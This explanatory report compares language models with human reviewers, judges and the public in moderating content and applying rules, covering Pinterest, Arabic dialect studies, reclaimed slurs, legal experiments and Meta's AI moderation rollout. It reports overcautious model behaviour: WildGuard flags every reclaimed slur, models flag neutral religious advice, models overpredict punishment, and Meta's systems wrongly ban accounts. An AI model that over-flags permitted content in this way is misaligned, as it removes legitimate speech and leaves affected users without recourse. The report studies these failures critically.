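Pinterest has compared models with professional reviewers. Dobi and colleagues describe how the company uses language models to estimate prevalence, which it defines as the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. The system has run daily for more than a year and costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Its labels don't trigger post removals.

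A model must pass a quality check before Pinterest uses it for a policy. Specialists label a test set, and the company compares the model's estimates with those from the majority vote of three human reviewers. It launches the measurement only if the differences are within unpublished limits for that policy. After launch, people check a random sample of the model's labels. If prevalence suddenly jumps, specialists also examine the flagged posts that affected the estimate most.

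The table shows the difference in percentage points between the models' F1 scores and those of one trained but non-expert reviewer. The specialists' labels were the reference standard.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | −1.8 | −0.6 |

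Dobi and colleagues say that the best single models do modestly worse than a single reviewer, but Gemini's F1 score was slightly higher than the single reviewer's on both policies. No model matched three reviewers. The majority of three model answers scored 5.2 points lower than the three reviewers on policy A and 3.3 points lower on policy B.

The models differed most in how readily they flagged content. On policy A, Gemini's recall was 4 points higher than the single reviewer's, but its false-positive rate was also 3.3 points higher. Claude's recall was 14 points lower than the reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower. When a violation is rare, Claude's lower false-positive rate could produce the better estimate even though its F1 score is worse. Pinterest optimises its prompts to reduce false positives for this reason.

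These are the company's own results, and it publishes only the differences, not the scores. They are still good evidence that a model can replace a single reviewer to measure a trend. They don't show whether the model should remove posts, because correcting an estimate doesn't help a user whose post was wrongly flagged.

### Languages other than English

Much less evidence exists for languages other than English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research showing that multilingual models moderate substantially better in English, and that results across fifteen African languages vary heavily by language. People in multilingual societies also mix languages in one sentence or write one language in the script of another, and most safety tests include no such text.

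The most detailed recent test, *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), uses 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment was sexist, using written guidelines with examples. They were unanimous on 65.9% of comments (Fleiss' kappa = 0.53).

The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra with older, smaller Arabic classifiers that they trained on the speakers' labels. On the three dialects combined, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.80, and the best of the main classifiers, AraBERT, had 0.77. GPT-5.6 Terra led by 6 points in Moroccan Arabic but by only half a point in Egyptian Arabic.

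The two kinds of model scored similarly but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, even though its prompt contained the speakers' definition of sexism. The trained classifiers missed implicit sexism and sexist statements about how women should behave. A platform that replaced one with the other would therefore change which people its mistakes harmed.

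Four language models built for Arabic did worse. None scored above 0.69 on the combined dialects, while a simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 0.70. But the simple model had learned from thousands of labelled comments, while the language models saw at most 24 examples, so the comparison doesn't show that they understand Arabic less well.

Models made more errors where the speakers disagreed, but disagreement doesn't explain all of their errors. The Egyptian speakers agreed with one another most often, yet the language models did worst on Egyptian comments. The human labels also came from a narrow group, with only three labellers per dialect, aged between 20 and 31. Older Egyptians or Moroccans might differ on which comments are religious advice and which are sexist.

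### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection or pride. The same word may be an attack when an outsider uses it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well AI systems tell the two uses apart. They used 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, a slur for gay men and a slur for women. At least five members of the targeted group had labelled each post.

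The systems agreed poorly with the majority of these annotators, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. Agreement was highest for the slur against women. For the slur against gay men, some model families scored slightly above zero and others below it. For the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

WildGuard, a specialised safety model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its accuracy was 37%, whereas labelling every post as reclaimed would have scored about 59%. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that baseline, and only with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Specialised models were not consistently better or worse than general ones.

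The longer prompt raised F1 scores for four systems but lowered them for Llama 3 and WildChat. It also changed the models' explanations, which repeated words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and no longer included details specific to each slur. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect a model's justifications more than its decisions.

When the researchers gave ShieldGemma, a safety model, an added sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to a uniform drop in the model's scores, which would mean it had become more lenient without getting better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the sentence may also have helped the model distinguish them a little. The researchers could not add such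 a sentence for WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, which makes those models' mistakes harder to correct.

The study probably overstates how badly the models interpret these posts. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the shorter prompt left this out. A model could interpret a post as the annotators did and still label it derogatory because it treated the author as an outsider. The longer prompt included both the definitions and this assumption, so it's unclear which of them helped.

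WildGuard's developers also designed it for requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted any harm it reported as a judgement that the slur was derogatory. The general models, which include GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are much less capable than those of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but no model can determine the author's identity from a post that doesn't reveal it.

### Which rules do models match well?

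Models seem to match people best on rules about what a post visibly contains. ModerationBench doesn't score each label separately, but the disagreements between models suggest this. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about sexual posts, both usually applied a label but chose different ones. When they disagreed about rudeness, it was often over whether there was a violation at all. Rudeness also accounted for 43% of all wrong flags when models worked from past decisions.

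Zhang and colleagues distinguished rules against offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions for causing harm. On X-Sensitive, a collection of sensitive social media posts, GPT-5.2 found 89% of the violations for wording, 38% for intent and 20% for instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 90%, 30% and 20%. In a dataset from OpenAI, GPT-5.2 found 90% of the intent violations and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 80%, so their weakness on intent depends partly on the material. Both models also produced many false positives for wording.

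The models often failed to distinguish between rules. For example, Llama 3.1 flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both the rule on harmful intent and the rule on instructions, although the question suggests intent but contains no instructions. When the correct answers under the two rules differed, the four models got both right in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

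When five people labelled 200 of the examples, they agreed with one another 83% of the time about instructions, compared with about 70% for wording and intent. An unclear rule therefore probably doesn't explain the models' trouble with instructions, and better models could plausibly fix it. The Bluesky researchers often couldn't agree among themselves on the right decision about rudeness, so a platform would first have to settle what its rudeness rule means.

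## Do language models apply rules and norms as people do?

A rule against rudeness depends on unwritten norms. Language models are very good at estimating what people in general think of a type of behaviour, but worse at predicting how people respond when someone breaks a norm. For written rules, how well a model does depends largely on whether researchers compare it with the public, judges or the law.

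### Estimating what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 555 scenarios, which pair 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In the United States, 555 people had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario.

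GPT-4.5's estimates missed the average answer by a mean of 0.68 points, and all 555 participants missed it by more. Participants could only give whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it was still closer than 553 of the participants. Three models from later in 2025, compared in the same way, were each closer than at least 96% of participants.

The table shows five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with people's average rating and each model's error. A minus sign means the model underestimated how appropriate people found the behaviour.

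| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

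None of the other models repeated GPT-4.5's largest error, but all four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so asking a second model is only a partly independent check.

Strimling and colleagues offer some tentative explanations. People probably took "read in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while the models may have treated it as reading a novel during the service. "Mumble" usually sounds like a criticism, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk during a film. Kissing in cinemas may also be more common in films and books than in real life.

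### Predicting an average and judging a case

The comparison favoured the models, because they had to estimate the average rating while the participants gave only their own opinions. Someone who hates chewing gum might rate chewing it on a date 1, even if they know that most people would rate it 5.

The published standard errors suggest that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person would be about 1.6 points from the average even when answering honestly. A tool that predicts the average can therefore get closer to it than a typical person does, and a tool that predicts a majority vote has the same advantage over individual labellers.

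Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, not a personal preference. They accept that a fairer test would also ask people to predict the average.

Even a perfect estimate of people's average rating would not be enough to decide a case, because the scale has no point at which behaviour becomes a violation. Kissing at the movies, for example, averaged 4.57 out of 9. A cinema manager would also know things the scenario leaves out, such as whether the couple are blocking someone's view or have the room to themselves.

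### How people respond to a violation

Knowing that people disapprove of something is different from knowing what they will do about it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested this with 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's and his brother's underwear. For each violation, at least three of 871 human raters chose what an observer would do and what an observer should do, from responses such as doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and telling an authority. The observer could be a close friend or relative, a distant acquaintance, or a stranger.

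People expected more restraint from observers who were less close to the violator. "Do nothing" made up 22% of their answers for close friends and relatives, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. All six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted too many sanctions. The open-weight models greatly overestimated gossip among acquaintances. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models chose gossip less often and verbal confrontation more often, while people still preferred restraint.

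GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, so their harshness seems to concern the response rather than the act. In the restaurant, they might agree with most people that a customer had behaved badly, but expect the other diners to make more of a fuss than those diners would.

The models also predicted less often than people did that close friends and relatives would themselves feel shame or guilt about what the person had done. These two emotions made up about 19% of the emotions people reported for these close observers, but only 4 to 11% of those the models predicted.

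The models matched people worst on whether strangers would intervene, but part of that drop may come from the measure. Rai and colleagues used F1 scores, which tend to fall when the predicted outcome is rare, and people rarely expected strangers to intervene. The raters also imagined reactions rather than observing them. The researchers note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If these raters did so, the models would be even further from real behaviour. To explain the mismatch, they suggest that training text may contain more outrage than everyday tolerance, or that later training may reward decisive answers, but they tested neither idea.

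### The guide dog and the parrot

With a written rule, researchers can test whether a model follows the text, the purpose or both. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this with short stories, including some about a restaurant that bans dogs to stop pets disturbing its customers. The stories cover every combination of breaking or respecting the text and the purpose:

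| Breaks the text? | Breaks the purpose? | Published story | New story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings a naughty monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

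The other rules banned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. The researchers asked 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to rate on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the character broke the rule. The published stories were already online, so a model could have memorised how people answered them. The researchers wrote the new stories after the models' training data ended.

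A rule's text and purpose both affected every model's answers, on old and new stories alike. Among people, breaking the text raised agreement by 3.08 points for the old stories and 2.78 for the new ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, but every model shifted in the same direction. The researchers argue that the models picked up a subtle difference between the two sets of stories. The human shift was small and only just statistically significant, so it supports that claim only modestly. But the models' success on new stories is good evidence against simple memorisation.

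In a later experiment, Nunes and colleagues tested four newer, smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They varied the system prompt and reversed the rating scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement. The median correlation between the models' average answers and people's was 0.91, and no correlation was below 0.77.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because half of the stories are easy. Suppose people's average ratings are 6.5 for the noisy dog, 4.5 for the guide dog, 3.5 for the parrot and 1.5 for the ordinary lunch. A tool that ignored purpose might rate them 7, 7, 1 and 1. It would be badly wrong about the guide dog and the parrot, but its correlation with people would still be 0.83. The better evidence is that purpose clearly affected every model's ratings under each prompt and version of the scale.

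### A narrower range of answers

People disagreed about the stories more than the models did. Nunes and colleagues had adjusted each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was still 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 1.16 for people. Some models gave exactly the same answer to a story every time.

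Running a model a hundred times is therefore a poor substitute for asking a hundred people. If a restaurant wants to know how many of its customers would object to a guide dog, the model's average answer may be about right, but its answers will show less disagreement than the customers' would.

### Telling a model to hurry

Flanagan and colleagues had found that people who must answer within 4 seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, while people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to its text. Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to the models' prompts. The models gave a single number with either reminder, so the reminders did not change how long they had to work on the answer.

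The reminders did not change the judgments of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved partly like people, finding a violation in 70% of text-only cases when told to wait and 54% when told to hurry. Claude 3 Opus shifted in the same direction on those cases, but when told to wait it also found more violations in purpose-only cases, where people find fewer. Among the newer, smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight when told to wait.

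The time limit is irrelevant to a model, so the researchers count ignoring the reminder as a sign of competence. They treat copying the human pattern as a possible sign of memorisation. By that reasoning, the models most like people did worst. A sentence with no bearing on the case changed some models' verdicts, which matters for anyone using such a tool.

The researchers also gave models more time in another way, by having them reason more before answering. Among five models available by July 2026, this made no significant difference for three, including GPT-5.5. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's text somewhat less weight, whereas people give it more after a delay.

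### A war crimes appeal

Researchers have also compared models with judges, who, unlike members of the public, are trained to apply rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, who had given 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The defendant was a senior officer who had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

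The experiment varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude. Some judges received a precedent that required this proof, which favoured overturning the conviction, while others received one that did not require it. The defendant either regretted the violence and had joined a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and mocked the court. Only the precedent was supposed to matter legally.

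The judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not significantly affected by sympathy. The 91 law students in a follow-up experiment had done much the same. When a sympathetic defendant faced a precedent that favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of judges.

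However, GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. The published figures imply that it upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them, compared with 98% when it favoured conviction. GPT-4o may have been biased towards agreeing with the lower court. It worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full documents were too long for it.

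Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one test, they told it to act as a legal realist, a judge who also considers morality and practical consequences. In the case of the sympathetic defendant, it reached the same verdict but gave more practical-sounding reasons. Definitions had a similar effect in the study of reclaimed slurs.

Posner and Saran doubt that following the law more closely makes GPT-4o the better judge. By that standard, law students would also be better judges than professional judges, which few people believe.

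### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes appeals are unusual, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann that involves a more ordinary case. A woman is seriously injured in a car her friend is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive all of it, but in the experiment Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

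The original experiment gave this case to 61 federal judges in eight versions, which varied three things:

- **The court.** Wyoming has a rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which tells judges to choose whichever state has the "most significant relationship" with the dispute. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived.
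- **The accident.** It happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- **Sympathy.** Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character.

GPT-5 judged each version 25 times and chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges did so 52% of the time:

| | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule (Wyoming) | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| Standard (South Dakota) | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

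Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the sympathetic party. But the judges seemed reluctant to limit the damages. They applied Kansas law in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. The sample is too small to be sure that this was a real preference.

If it was real, some of these departures were attempts to do justice. Two Wyoming judges openly broke the rule, citing a public policy exception to avoid the limit. Under the South Dakota standard, a judge could reach the same result without appearing to break a rule.

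Posner and Saran warn against calling every departure an error. They doubt that South Dakota's standard always requires judges to apply the law of the shared home state, because it also requires them to consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it occurred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That may have been a legitimate use of discretion.

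This warning matters a great deal for the 52% figure, since 26 of the judges' 29 departures were under the standard. But in 14 of those 26, the judge reasoned that the two people lived in different states, although the driver had moved away only after the accident. That was a mistake on any reading, because the legal test is where they lived at the time of the accident. The judges also had just 50 minutes and no clerks.

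Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-4.1 scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, so it was apparently choosing the shared home state whatever the law required, rather than guessing.

### One question, nine wordings

The US federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's landscaping insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models can show how people ordinarily use language because they learn from so much text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance scenarios that already had about 30 human answers each.

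The researchers put every scenario to 15 models in nine wordings. In one, they asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the options, added a negative or asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Three models gave the same verdict on every scenario when asked the basic yes-or-no question.

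GPT-4, the best model, was more consistent than that first figure suggests. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings on only five of the 138 scenarios, but under at least seven of the nine on 125. In one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people too. Still, leaving out the four most troublesome wordings raised the share of unanimous results across all models to only 33%.

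The match with people was also limited. GPT-4 did best, with an R² of 0.60 between its answers and the share of people who thought the customer was covered. With the most favourable threshold, it agreed with the human majority on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4's answer strongly favoured coverage.

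### How far have newer models overtaken this?

Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond learning from text, to test Newsom's argument about the amount of text, so their results are a poor guide to how wording affects current models. They cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording when allowed to reason first. When Posner and Saran changed GPT-5's instructions in the car accident case, it still followed the law every time.

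Newer models have made less clear progress on matching people. In the follow-up, GPT-5's answers still correlated poorly with people's. The studies use different measures, which may partly explain why correlations were high on the stories about dogs and parrots. GPT-4's R² of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of 0.77, about the same as the lowest result in the later experiment by Nunes and colleagues. Their stories also state the rule's purpose, whereas the insurance question depends on what ordinary people take a word such as "accessory" to mean.

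Researchers also disagree about how closely a model must match people's judgments. Purushothama and colleagues discuss a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of lay people on 78% of questions from real cases. Martínez considers this a good result because the courts matched lay opinion no better. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should not rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. Both views are reasonable, since Martínez compares the model with existing courts, while Purushothama and colleagues compare it with what a litigant is entitled to expect.

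### Matching the law, the judges or the public

A model can apply the law perfectly and still agree with judges barely more often than chance. If GPT-5 had decided the same 61 car accident cases as the judges, it would have agreed with them in 32, or 52%. Given how often each would have chosen Kansas, chance alone would produce agreement in about 51.5% of cases, so Cohen's kappa would be only 0.02. GPT-5 might therefore suit a court that wanted the formal law applied consistently, but it would not suit one that wanted to reproduce its judges' decisions.

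Public judgment is a third standard for comparison, and how well the models match it depends on the task. They estimate average approval well, and they respond to a rule's text and purpose roughly as people do. They are worse at predicting what people will tolerate or how people understand a disputed word. A restaurant could reasonably use a model to draft a list of behaviour that most diners would dislike, but the model might be a poor guide to whether those diners want anyone thrown out.

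Newer models are better at following stated law but not clearly better at matching people. GPT-5's estimates of appropriateness were further from the human averages than GPT-4.5's (0.81 points versus 0.68), although they tracked the differences between scenarios slightly better. The models that overestimated punishment included some leading models from late 2025.

In the war crimes case, the newer Gemini 3 Pro matched the judges less closely than GPT-4o did. Its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by an average of about 60 percentage points across the four versions of the case, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. It also matched the law students less closely. Some of the difference between the models may come from the materials, because Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents and GPT-4o had only summaries of the longest ones.

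## What has happened when tools made the decisions?

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers already had people's answers to compare with the tool's. Most decisions that a tool makes for a platform or a government can't be checked this way, so the evidence has to come from company statistics, complaints, appeals and the occasional public inquiry.

### Meta's move to language models

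For years, Meta combined its own AI with human moderators from outside companies such as Accenture. In May 2025 it wrote that language models were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on new AI tools, which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes as built on large language models.

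Meta (2026) promised to introduce the new systems over several years, each one only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. It also planned to rely less on outside moderators, but people would keep a "key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta also reported that the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It said they worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the previous systems covered about 80 languages.

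The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models now handle roughly half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. Meta plans to raise the share above 90% for some types of content. The newspaper expects this to save the company billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason is quality.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells some of the stories the New York Times reported in July about people who had lost their accounts. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review. Athenia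 Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta staff on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the bans are not evidence about the language models' accuracy, but they are still evidence of how hard it is to get a mistake corrected. Constantin writes that Meta had said AI would handle appeals, which conflicts with the announcement's promise of a "key role" for people. But that promise doesn't necessarily mean that a person reads every appeal. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review.

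On 25 November, Aisha Down reported in the Guardian that Meta employees were worried about the change. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), one employee said that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anybody who can help. These employees can see problems that outsiders can't, but they gave no error rates, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may be biased against the replacement.

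*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the news site bdnews24's summary of the same article, reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may be real, but more people may also have heard of the group and contacted it. The count doesn't show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

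Meta denied any political bias. It said that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

### What does "13% fewer mistakes" mean?

The figure may well be right, but Meta hasn't published enough for anyone else to check it. A spokesman had given the same two percentages in July, so either the results hadn't changed by November or Meta was repeating old ones. Both percentages are much smaller than the March result for sexual solicitation, where mistakes fell by over 60%. If the tests are comparable, some other areas must have improved by less than 13%, or got worse.

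To check the figure, outsiders would first need to know how Meta chose the sample and how often people made mistakes on it. A drop from 10 wrong removals per 100 to 8.7 is a 13% improvement, and so is a drop from 1 to 0.87. Even with an error rate 13% lower, a model that judges twice as many posts as people did will make 74% more mistakes.

They would also need to know the reference standard for deciding which removals were mistakes. Meta hasn't said whether one specialist, a panel or another model made that judgment. It also hasn't said which people the AI beat, which matters because Pinterest's results showed that one reviewer is easier to beat than three voting together.

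Results for each language would be especially useful, because the average can improve while some languages get worse. Suppose people make mistakes equally often in every language, and 90% of the test posts are in English. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people in English and 50% more in all other languages, it makes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes overall, or 13% fewer. Meta's average and its employees' complaints about other languages could therefore both be true.

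Finally, an average counts all mistakes equally unless Meta weights them by severity, so removing a joke would count as much as deleting a family's business account over a false accusation of fraud. A system could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage if its mistakes led to more account bans.

The figures Meta does publish have a similar problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but it is a share of all content rather than of removals. If people produced 300 billion pieces of content, 0.1% would be 300 million wrong removals. That would be 3% of all removals if Meta removed 10 billion pieces, but 30% if it removed 1 billion. (In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false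 positives.)

The same reports show how much estimates of rule-breaking content can depend on the people who label the posts. The estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. Meta is now starting to use AI for this kind of measurement as well, which could hide any mistakes that the measuring AI shares with the AI that removes posts.

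### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals are often the only evidence of mistakes that outsiders can see, but an overturn rate covers only the decisions that people appealed. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and people appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. That makes 200 justified appeals and 180 unjustified ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it will overturn 53% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all its removals were wrong.

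A low overturn rate can be just as misleading. If the platform sends all 380 appeals back to the same tool with the same information, the tool may repeat every decision. The overturn rate will then be zero, even though the 1,000 wrong removals remain.

In the European Union, users can also take a dispute to an independent out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission reported that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in just over half of the cases they closed. This is good evidence that the platforms' own complaint systems leave some mistakes uncorrected, but weak evidence of how common mistakes are, because so few people take their dispute that far. Some bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe, also decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't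 supply the disputed content, so a decision can be overturned without anyone examining whether it was wrong.

The Act also requires the largest platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. This is nearly what outsiders would need to check Meta's figure, at least for Europe. But if a platform calculates its error rate from successful appeals, the number will have the same weaknesses as an overturn rate.

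Appeals are better at revealing the same mistake made many times. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions independently, describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia in its 2024 paper *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. A human reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software, working as intended, then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

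Appeals can also supply facts that the tool didn't have. In February 2024, Meta received over seven million appeals against removals for hate speech. About 80% of the people appealing used a new option to explain their post. A third of those said it was a joke, and a fifth said they wanted to raise awareness. Some of these explanations must be false, but others will be true and change how the post should be judged. A successful appeal can therefore mean that the first decision was reasonable given the information available.

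Missed violations rarely appear in appeals, because somebody has to see the post, report it and persist when the platform leaves it up. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed the threats only after she had complained twice through people she knew at the company. Without those contacts, the two missed threats might never have appeared in any record of Meta's mistakes.

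### The Oversight Board on automation

The Board accepts that a platform of Meta's size can't find violations without software, and it has never asked Meta to stop automating. Its criticism is about context, emergencies and appeals.

One of the Oversight Board's earliest cases concerned an Instagram post from Brazil with eight photographs showing symptoms of breast cancer. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed it because five of the photographs showed nipples. Meta's rules allowed such pictures for breast cancer awareness, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. After the Board's decision, Meta improved its detection of such signals. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

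Software can also miss a threat that depends on context. In a case from Poland, a post showed a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves". The post called for transgender people to kill themselves, but Meta's automated systems didn't recognise this. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism online, gives a newer example, in which a juice box emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". These cases are useful for testing whether language models recognise meanings that older classifiers missed.

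During the war in Gaza in 2023, Meta lowered the thresholds of its classifiers for several policies, including hate speech and graphic violence, on content from Israel and Gaza. The classifiers missed fewer violations but removed many more harmless posts. One of these posts was a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital. Software removed it and then rejected the user's appeal, using the classifier's score both times. Meta's staff had chosen the lower thresholds, so the extra removals resulted partly from a human decision about which mistakes to accept.

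On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board decided the bullseye case, its first about a permanent ban. The Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta handles banned accounts in general. It received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission, most of them from users who didn't understand their own bans or thought the bans were wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments can't show how often Meta is wrong, but they do show that this kind of complaint recurs.

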